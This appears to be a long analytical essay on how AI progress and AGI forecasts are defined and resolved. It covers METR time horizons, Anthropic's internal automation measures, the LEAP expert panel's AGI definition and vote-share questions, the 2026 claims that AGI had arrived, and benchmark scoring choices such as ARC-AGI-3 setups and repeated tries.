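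Cotra's earlier forecast shows that time horizons make a usable forecasting question. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. A work week is about 40 hours, so progress was near the top of that range. A strict judge would still have to decide whether a result from the new tasks can settle a forecast about the old ones. METR acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that an earlier change of tasks had slightly changed the quantity it was estimating.

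Doublings of the time horizon also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Forecasters who extend the trend should be careful about including the years when models' time horizons were in that easier range.

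METR says that a time horizon of eight hours does not mean AI can do a professional's daily work. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects time horizons for all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. The people METR times are new to each task, and an employee who knows the project would be faster. A computer can usually score these tasks, which is not true of the work in most jobs, and AI does substantially worse when people judge its work as a whole.

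Tests on real work support the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons on work inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style figures estimated from the same models' scores on a general index of AI capability. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some of the difference may come from converting index scores into hours, but a gap this large is not surprising if time horizons vary as much as METR expects.

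The November update also included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. AI is much better at writing a program than at deciding which program is worth writing, even when each task would take a researcher a week.

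### Three measures of AI's part in research

Time horizons measure what AI can do on test tasks, not how much of a company's research it does. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that results on such tests may not reflect automation in practice, and propose tracking automation more directly. Anthropic published three such measures in 2026, and their headline numbers are easy to confuse.

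| Measure | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Work led by AI | 26% in August 2026 | In how much of Anthropic's AI research and development does Claude do most of the work under human supervision? |
| Code written by AI | 80% or over 90%, reported in June 2026 | How much of Anthropic's code does Claude write? |
| Choice of next step | 64% in April 2026 | How often does Claude match a researcher's judgment about what to do next? |

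Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* with an estimate that Claude led 26% of its internal AI research and development work. The Chinese news site IT之家 (2026) explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories within a larger hierarchy. Claude examined how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude grader then rated the tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The share led by Claude was up from under 1% in February, and Claude did none of this work fully autonomously.

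Claude was therefore judging its own contribution. A separate grader helps catch careless ratings, but the rater and grader could share a bias, such as giving AI too much credit for work that a person largely planned. People who know the projects could check this by rating a random sample of the same tasks. The result also depends on how Anthropic counts tasks, just as Nilsson's 80% depended on how to count jobs. If AI leads 26 of 100 categories, but those categories take up only 5% of researchers' time, the share of work that AI leads could be either 26% or 5%.

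The required level of AI involvement matters even more. AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments rethink their plans if AI "substantially" automates more than 50% of AI research. By Anthropic's ratings, AI had clearly passed that threshold by August if collaboration is enough, but was barely halfway to it if AI has to lead.

When AI writes most of a company's code, research does not speed up by the same proportion. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases, but did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research. Redwood Research had predicted in 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, engineers would probably be less than twice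 as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

Headlines about Anthropic's June 2026 report give different figures for the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes. The Next Web's was *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and The Decoder's was *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. A question about this share should specify whether it counts lines or finished changes, and whether code that an engineer rewrites still counts as Claude's.

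Anthropic separately tested how well Claude judges what to do next in a project, which the shares of work and code don't measure. The Next Web describes the experiment as testing whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. It reports that Claude "matched the human's judgment" 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If these percentages measure how often Claude picked the same step as the researcher, even 100% would not show that it picked better ones.

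A company's three numbers could change independently. If people chose every experiment and Claude wrote every line of code, the share of code written by AI would be 100%, but the share of work led by AI might be close to zero. A model could also be better than the company's researchers at choosing the next step even if they never asked it to choose one.

### Rewriting Kruel's question

These measures help specify what Kruel left undefined when asking about machines "as good as humans" at engineering and programming. One possible version of the question is "When will an AI system first do two-week engineering and programming projects about as well as experienced professionals?" The table defines each part.

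| Part | Definition |
|---|---|
| System | One AI product that any company can buy; it may run many copies of itself and use ordinary software |
| Tasks | 100 programming projects and 100 projects in mechanical, electrical or civil engineering, all from companies' recent unpublished work and all possible to do at a computer |
| Comparator | Paid professionals with at least five years' experience in the field, who are new to the project and need about two weeks for it |
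| Threshold | In each set of 100, reviewers accept the AI's work at a rate no more than 10 percentage points below the professionals' rate |
| Conditions | One attempt, no human help after the written instructions, a limit of two weeks, and a cost no higher than the professional's pay |
| Judge and evidence | Three engineers review each result without knowing who produced it, and a majority decides whether a company could use it; an independent organization named in the question runs the test each January and publishes the results |
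| Date | The day the organization publishes the first passing result; if it skips a year, nobody scores the question |

If reviewers accept 70% of the professionals' programming projects, the AI needs at least 60%. This 10-point margin replaces "roughly" and allows for luck. If the AI and the professionals each submit 100 projects and both have a true acceptance rate of 70%, the AI would fall more than 10 points behind only about one time in twenty. The AI has to pass both the programming and engineering sets, so excellent programming cannot make up for poor engineering.

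The clairvoyant could answer this question by looking up the organization's reports, but someone has to fund them. Two hundred projects of 80 hours each would take 16,000 hours of professional work, or about eight working years, and cost $1.6 million at $100 an hour. The organization would also need new projects every January, because developers could train on the old ones. Unless it has the money in advance, the test might never be run, as with Metaculus's question.

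The rewrite leaves out construction sites, laboratories, and projects that take months or involve persuading colleagues. It also lowers the human standard, because a professional new to a project works more slowly than one who has spent years on it. Changing these details could move the date considerably, and respondents could not indicate that they thought a different version mattered more.

This milestone is also a poor test of whether AI can speed up its own development. An AI could transform machine-learning research and still fail because it could not design a bridge. It might also pass without being able to direct research, because every project begins with instructions from someone who has already decided what to build.

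For the same reason, the test could not settle the forecasts that Kruel collected. Monica Anderson gave 2026 as the year with a 50% chance for the four fields, but Anderson was forecasting machines that could turn a real situation into a formal problem. In the rewritten question, a person does much of that work before the AI starts.

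## An expert panel that defines AGI by cost and skill

Testing AI on 200 fresh projects every year would be expensive and would cover only two fields. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, has a cheaper way to handle broad questions. It asks a standing panel of experts for forecasts, and where no measurement exists, it proposes that the same panel later decide what happened.

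*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which Tetlock co-wrote, describes the group, known as LEAP. Of its 339 experts, 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. The institute has surveyed them about once a month since June 2025. It puts the same questions to about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of the intelligence community's tournament in a given year.

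Sarma and colleagues noted that computer scientists and economists tend to forecast different stages of AGI. On LEAP, both professions answer the same questions, and Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between their answers, few of which were statistically significant. This suggests that the professions usually disagree partly because they have different events in mind. Individual experts still disagree a great deal. On questions that let panelists express uncertainty, about half of the total variation came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

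A standing panel also makes trends easier to interpret. In its first and eighth surveys, about nine months apart, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among the 264 people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because these are the same people, a change in who replied cannot explain the rise. They might have understood the levels differently the second time, since the institute's example of level 9, a "technology of the millennium", changed from the printing press or the Industrial Revolution in 2025 to agriculture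 in 2026.

### What LEAP's definition of AGI excludes

The eighth survey ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists, and in which year this would happen if it did. To count as AGI, an AI system must meet every condition in the table.

| Condition | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Commercially available | A model that its developer uses only internally |
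| Outperforms the 90th-percentile professional | A system that is only as good as a typical professional |
| In every primarily non-physical occupation | A system that masters every office job except one |
| Compared with performance in 2025 | A human standard that rises as people improve |
| On at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation | A system that can do only the routine 80% of each job |
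| Running cost at most five times the cost of human labor | A system that uses $600 of computing to do $100 of work |

LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, so a system could qualify without being able to wire a house or assemble Metaculus's model Ferrari. The definition is much more specific than "most economically valuable work", but several of its conditions would be hard to check.

The 90% threshold raises the problem that LessWrong readers found in Nilsson's employment test. Suppose a lawyer's job consists of 50 tasks and AI fails at five of them, including questioning witnesses. If every task counts equally, the AI meets the threshold even if those five tasks take up half the lawyer's week. The same could be true of every other occupation, so AI might meet LEAP's definition of AGI while every office still needed people.

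Fixing the human standard at 2025 keeps it from changing, but a judge in 2050 could not hire a professional from 2025 to take a test. Few occupations have records showing how well their top tenth performed that year. The definition also doesn't specify whether the professionals may use the AI tools that many of them had in 2025.

The cost limit is generous, since few employers would replace a worker with something five times as expensive. It is also hard to verify, because outsiders see a model's price but not what the developer spends to run it. LEAP's published definition, unlike the AI Impacts survey's, makes no exception for work in which being human is an advantage, so a strict panelist could deny that AGI exists because people still prefer to confess to a human priest.

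Summaries of the definition tend to omit some of these conditions. A footnote in the institute's announcement describes the event as a commercial system outperforming "the top human performance" on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. This raises the human standard from the 90th percentile to the best, replaces a number with a vague phrase, and omits the cost. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), an article on whether anyone can score a forecast of AGI in 2027, keeps the cost limit but drops the word "every", describing the task requirement as beating the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks. Suppose there are 100 occupations with equal numbers of tasks, and a system can do all the tasks in 92 of them but only 20% of the tasks in the other eight. It can do 93.6% of all tasks, so it meets Lee's version of the requirement but not the institute's.

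### The forecast dates

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that agreement, the experts' median year for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

It would be a mistake to read 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. Half of 80% is 40%, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. It reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because multiplying two medians does not give the exact forecast of any one expert.)

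These dates are later than the 2047 that researchers gave for HLMI (tasks) in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, even though LEAP's experts answered after three more years of rapid progress. This is surprising because machines that met the HLMI standard, which includes physical work, would also meet nearly all of LEAP's conditions, so LEAP's AGI should arrive first. LEAP's experts are a different group, with many economists and policy specialists, and they also had to allow for the time a system might take to reach the market and convince a majority of the panel. Neither difference obviously explains the later dates, and the gap between forecasts for tasks and occupations is similarly unexplained.

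### From eight-hour tasks to AGI

The same survey asked when an AI model would have an 80% time horizon of at least eight hours on software tasks.

| Group | Eight-hour software tasks | AGI, if panelists agree on it before 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2030 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 2047 |
| Public | 2037 | Not reported |

The same experts answered both questions, so much of the 20-year gap between the two dates must come from the definitions rather than from differences between optimists and pessimists. One event requires software skills on well-specified tasks, while the other requires nearly all the skills of every office profession. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reports that these horizons are about as long for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, partly because models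 perceive images poorly.

How long AI takes to close such a gap depends on the pace of progress. Suppose AI's time horizon on the hardest office tasks is 100 times shorter than on software tasks, a gap of about 6.6 doublings. Closing it would take a little over two years if time horizons double every four months, and about 20 years if they double every three years.

The experts seem to have expected something close to the slower pace. Their median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. Eight hours is 1.2 doublings longer, and they did not expect it until 2030, which implies a doubling time of two and a half to three years. Both forecasts cover the same kind of software task, so a difference in definitions cannot explain the slow growth. Either the experts expected progress to slow sharply, or they did not compare their two answers. Some may also have doubted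 that METR would have enough long tasks to measure such a result.

The definitions therefore don't account for a fixed number of years of the gap. LEAP's definition of AGI sets how much further AI has to go after it can do a day's software work, and the expected pace determines how long that takes. The pace may differ between kinds of work. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because computers can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to appear. An expert could reasonably expect fast progress on METR's tasks and slow progress on management or diplomacy.

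The institute could separate these explanations by changing one condition at a time. For example, it could randomly split the panel into thirds and ask one group about the existing definition, one about the same definition limited to software engineers, and one about a version with the typical professional as the human standard. If limiting the question to software engineers moved the median from 2050 to 2032, the range of occupations would explain most of the gap.

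### How the time-horizon forecasts turned out

When the survey opened on April 20, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This was already above the public's forecast and within half an hour of the other two.

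Whether the model had passed all three forecasts depends on how METR fits its curve. In a March note on its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) suggested that its 80% time horizons should perhaps be about 20% higher, though it could not rule out anything from no increase to a 50% increase. An extra 20% would raise the result to 3 hours 43 minutes, above every group's median. A question that relies on METR's figure should therefore specify which version of the method counts.

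The forecasters seem to have extended an older trend. An increase from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in just over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months. According to Cotra, time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, which is nearly the same pace. If the panel had assumed a doubling every four months, it would have forecast more than six hours.

That would probably have been closer. For GPT-5, the 50% time horizon was about 5.5 times the 80% one. By the November update from Kinniment and colleagues, recent models had reached a 50% horizon of a work week. If that ratio still holds, their 80% horizon would be roughly seven hours, close to the eight hours that the median expert expected in 2030.

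Panelists had made similar mistakes before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, as of the fourth survey in late 2025, results on AI benchmarks had outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while experts had underestimated it less. On LEAP's question about eight-hour tasks, however, superforecasters gave an earlier date than experts.

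The panel learned within three weeks that its time-horizon forecasts were probably too low, but it may have to wait decades to check its AGI forecast. Experts who underestimated progress on software have some reason to move their AGI dates earlier. How far depends on how well they think software skills predict skill at other office work, which they can't determine from the time-horizon results.

### Why 23% was not a probability

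LEAP's first survey included a broader question that had no measurement like METR's to resolve it. The institute described three states AI might reach by the end of 2030. In the "slow progress" scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can make coffee in some homes. In the "rapid progress" scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. A "moderate progress" scenario falls in between.

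Panelists then predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched the state of AI. On average, the experts predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. Murphy and colleagues originally reported the first figure as a "23% chance" that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario.

A predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The expert expects 80% of panelists to recognize rapid progress if it happens, and 15% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't, because lesser advances impress them. This expert should give different answers to four questions that sound alike.

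| Question | The expert's answer |
|---|---|
| What is the chance of rapid progress? | 10% |
| What is the chance that most panelists will choose "rapid"? | 10% |
| What share will choose "rapid", on average? | 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15% = 21.5% |
| What is the most likely share? | 15% |

The institute scored the answers by squared error, so the expert could expect the best score by giving the average share, 21.5%. Reporting that answer as a probability would more than double the expert's real estimate.

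A reader also cannot infer the probability from the share. Suppose two experts both answer 30%. The first thinks there is a 30% chance of rapid progress and expects the panel to be unanimous either way. The second is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 30% of panelists to exaggerate and call it rapid.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, raised this problem with an analogy. Suppose someone asks what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. Nearly all of them will agree, so the percentage will be close to 0 or 100. Bouchard argued that a forecaster who saw a 51% chance of an eruption should answer 100%, which hides the 51% estimate.

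Under squared-error scoring, though, that forecaster does best by answering 51%, because an answer of 100% is penalized too heavily if the volcano doesn't erupt. When a panel is sure to be unanimous and correct, the best answer therefore equals the probability, and the institute's original description would have been accurate. But people disagree about AI progress far more than about eruptions. A panelist would also have to know the scoring rule and work out its consequences during a long survey, and Bouchard doubted that respondents could do this reliably.

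At least one forecaster on the panel did misunderstand the question. In the discussion below Bouchard's post, this forecaster admitted describing it as asking for the chance that a scenario would win the most votes, and considered the mistake decent evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful. Murphy and colleagues also described the question inconsistently. In their summary, they wrote that panelists predicted whether "the average LEAP panelist" would choose each scenario, which differs from both the actual question and the forecaster's version.

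Bouchard could not persuade the institute that it had made an error, and credits the writer titotal with convincing it. The critique by titotal distinguished three questions: the one readers wanted answered, the one in the report's footnote, and the one the panelists received. By December 2, 2025, the institute had corrected its report, which now states that the average expert predicts that 23% of panelists will say AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

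The corrected report matches the question, but readers still can't tell which question each panelist answered. If some gave their own probability of rapid progress and others predicted a vote, the 23% figure averages different quantities, as does a pooled forecast from people who understand "human-level" differently.

A summary can also lose the accurate wording of a full report. Good Judgment complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's blog post on LEAP's fifth survey lacked the nuance of the full report. Good Judgment has a stake because it promotes superforecasters' skills, and the survey asked when AI would beat superforecasters.

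### Were the three scenarios fair?

Bouchard first objected that even the slow scenario described large advances and that panelists could not choose "less than this". Bouchard worried that calling it "slow" would push people toward expecting more. One of LEAP's authors replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so someone who expected almost no progress could still pick "slow", and that other questions covered lower levels of progress. Some respondents had even objected that the slow scenario had already happened.

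Progress in software has supported the people who thought the slow scenario was modest. Handling half of all eight-hour jobs is roughly a 50% time horizon of eight hours, which Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded on METR's tasks in early 2026, almost five years before the scenario's date. However, real freelance jobs are less tidy than METR's tasks, and the scenario also includes household robots. Bouchard pointed out that Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. A panelist in 2030 may therefore have to choose a single scenario for a world where software has reached the "rapid" scenario but household robots have not reached the "slow" one.

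### The case for letting a panel decide

Intersubjective resolution means settling a question by what a panel of people will later say, instead of by an outside measurement. The institute needed something like it because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, which would leave no way to score panelists on their own probability of rapid progress. If panelists predict the panel's vote instead, the institute can count the votes and reward the most accurate forecasters.

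The method also lets forecasters address more important questions than Spanish bond yields. No instrument measures "the general level of AI progress", but a few hundred specialists can judge it by weighing many kinds of evidence together. The method gives stubborn experts a reason to set aside their own views, because someone who will always insist that progress has been slow can still score well by predicting that most colleagues will disagree.

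The drawback is that forecasters have to predict the panelists' opinions as well as events. If panelists become harder to impress as they get used to AI, the share choosing "rapid" could fall while the technology stays the same. The panel as a whole can also misjudge progress, and a forecaster who predicts that mistake will score better than one who predicts the progress correctly.

titotal's remedy was to ask for both. Panelists would first give their own probability of each scenario, which nobody can score, and then predict what the panel will say, which the institute can score. Comparing the answers would show how much each expert trusts the panel, and the first question would give people who want to answer it directly a place to do so. It would also make a long survey longer, which LEAP's authors have reason to avoid because tired respondents answer less carefully.

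The AGI question in the eighth survey avoids the worst of the confusion because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, not the size of the vote. But it still combines a forecast of when a qualifying system will exist with a forecast of when the panel will agree that it qualifies. A panelist who expects such a system in 2040 but thinks colleagues will argue about it for five years should answer 2045. The institute planned LEAP as a three-year project, so any panel that meets in 2050 will probably consist of different people, and today's forecasters have to guess how strictly its members will apply the definition.

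## General reasoning as the standard: the 2026 claims that AGI had arrived

A future LEAP panel may argue for years about whether some system is AGI, but in September 2026 two executives gave their own answers within days of a product launch. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called this the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On September 6, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived."

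Both companies gain if customers believe AGI has arrived. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that Huang mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) adds that he promised 400,000 more. TechSpot (2026) points out that Huang had already declared once that year that AGI had arrived, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. If he had defined AGI the first time, readers could have checked whether his claim was already true then or became true only with Astra.

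### The AGI Society's comparison

Neither man named a definition or a test, so the AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed. These included Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test, METR's time horizons, and a set of ten tasks from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The society said there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

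Astra's results were impressive but uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (research-level mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use), and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Astra had no results for some of the proposed tests, including the Lovelace test, which asks whether a machine can create something its designers cannot account for. For that test and the Turing test, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

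The society also distinguished Astra from OpenAI's other systems. A more capable internal model produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra helped to formalize and verify it. The discovery of the proof would support Brockman's claim if he had meant all of OpenAI's models together, but only Astra's help with formalizing and verifying it supports a claim about Astra alone.

The society has an interest in how AGI is defined. It runs a conference and a journal on AGI, and its list of older tests draws on a survey presented at that conference. If a chipmaker can declare AGI achieved, the researchers who built a field around the idea lose influence over what it means, so they have a reason to favor demanding tests. But the comparison uses scores published by OpenAI and others, which readers can check, and it includes the results that favor Astra.

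Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and pointed to the ten tasks. He and Brundage had proposed that a system completing at least eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. The consultancy Forrester objected to this test too, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, because Marcus had already helped write a different definition of AGI and several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence. Without a fixed threshold, critics can raise the standard as easily as Huang can lower it.

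### A score from human intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus helped to write, appeared eleven months before Astra. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's, and excludes physical abilities and specialized job skills. To make the definition measurable, the paper takes ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by studying which mental test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each domain is worth 10% of a total score, and 100% means AGI.

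| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2% | 4% |
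| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of a person met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Tell which of two notes is higher | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much of a text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

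Each domain divides into smaller abilities with their own points. On-the-spot reasoning has four points for induction, two each for deduction and for understanding what other people believe, and one each for planning and for adapting to feedback. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10, losing two points on induction and the one for adapting.

The total rose by 30 points in about two and a half years, but the table shows that the whole gain came from seven domains. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve. This is a good reason not to extend a straight line through the two scores, which would reach 100% in early 2029. Unless someone finds a way to give AI long-term memory, the total can never exceed 90%.

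This is also the main objection to averaging. An employee who forgot everything overnight would be nearly useless in most jobs, however good at mathematics, but a missing memory lowers the total by only ten points. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a family of averages that penalize weak domains to different degrees. One of them takes the square root of each domain's score, averages the roots and squares the result, which lowers GPT-5 from 57% to 49%. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. Combining a range of such averages gives GPT-5 about 24%.

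Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated this objection. They warn that a system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory would suffer from a form of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total. The objection doesn't affect their threshold for AGI, because a system can reach 100% only with full marks in every domain. It does matter when someone describes GPT-5 as 57% of the way to AGI, or when a question writer sets the threshold at 90%.

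Hendrycks and colleagues say, however, that a score of 100% represents somebody who has mastered all the tested areas, not just somebody with a college degree. Many well-educated adults would presumably score lower, even though 100% is supposed to represent them.

A forecasting question based on this score would also have to name a grader, because people grade the AI by hand and different graders may reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of supplying a fixed test, partly so that companies can't train on the answers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists other choices the definition leaves open, including how to adapt human tests to machines, what memory aids to allow, and whether it is enough for an AI to perform well only when prompted.

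There seems to be no official score for Astra. In August 2026 the project's website listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), published in November, still used scores from the original paper. A question that required a total of 100% could stay open because nobody had graded the latest models, much as Metaculus's weak question can't resolve until someone runs the Atari test.

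### Learning unfamiliar games

Another way to measure general reasoning is to test how quickly a system learns something new. ARC Prize, which makes the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. To set a human standard, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, recorded the median number of actions taken by those who finished it.

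Models improved at these games quickly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the two models. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, but OpenAI argued that the official test setup lowered its score by discarding the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests that kept the reasoning and summarized older parts of the conversation. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standard setup so that comparisons are fair.

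ARC Prize tested Astra in two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the "provider adapter", OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter.

These two figures also come from different reasoning settings, which control how long the model reasons. At the "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8% in the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter. Across all settings, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter.

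Suppose a forecasting question had asked whether any AI would score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September 2026. The answer would be yes only if scores with the adapter counted. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates" the benchmark and gives the 99.9% score, so a judge who relied on it would resolve the question as yes. A judge who looked up the standard score would resolve it as no.

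The adapter's score is better evidence for a question about whether AI can learn unfamiliar games. The people in ARC Prize's tests could remember what they were thinking a move earlier, and the adapter gives Astra a similar advantage without telling it anything about the games. With the adapter, Astra at its maximum setting needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games.

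The standard score is more useful for comparing companies, because every model gets the same setup. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed under these conditions, where the model has to decide what is worth writing down. That skill is reasonable to test, but it is narrower than learning a game. Question writers should choose a setup based on what they want to know, and state the reasoning setting and any cost limit.

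Even a score of 99.9% does not make Astra AGI by ARC Prize's own definition, which covers any skill a human can acquire. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this after testing Astra.

### One try or sixteen

A definition has to specify the number of tries and whether one success is enough or every try must succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each variant in a family four times.

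The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they would get all 16 answers right in only 86% of families. The five included GPT-6 Astra, the model Huang and Brockman were talking about.

| Requirement | GPT-6 Astra's result |
|---|---|
| At least one right answer in 16 tries | 100% of families |
| A right answer on a single try | 96.8% of questions |
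| Right answers on all 16 tries | 83.4% of families |

If a question writer sets the threshold at 95% without specifying the number of tries, Astra passes under the first two requirements and fails under the third. A judge also can't calculate one result from another. If every answer had an independent 96.8% chance of being right, Astra would get all 16 right in only 59% of families (0.968¹⁶). The real figure is higher because its mistakes are concentrated on particular questions.

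The right reliability requirement depends on how people will use the system. A mathematician who can check a proof may need only one good attempt in 16, but a company that lets AI handle refunds without supervision needs it to work nearly every time.

It is not clear how people would do under the strictest requirement. Four people each tried one question from every family once, and 90.8% of their answers were right. Kelly and colleagues did not test anyone on the variants or ask anyone to repeat a question, so a definition that demands 16 right answers out of 16 might exclude many humans. They also selected the questions in ways that favor people over AI. They kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and dropped families whose original question fewer than three of the four people had solved.

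### Forecasts that are still open

Shane Legg's 2011 forecast used Kruel's undefined term "human-level", but he has since explained what he means. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), he defines "minimal AGI" as an AI that can do every mental task most people can do. He gave nearly the same definition in his interview with Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, so he has kept to it for some time. In November 2026, according to Digg, he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%.

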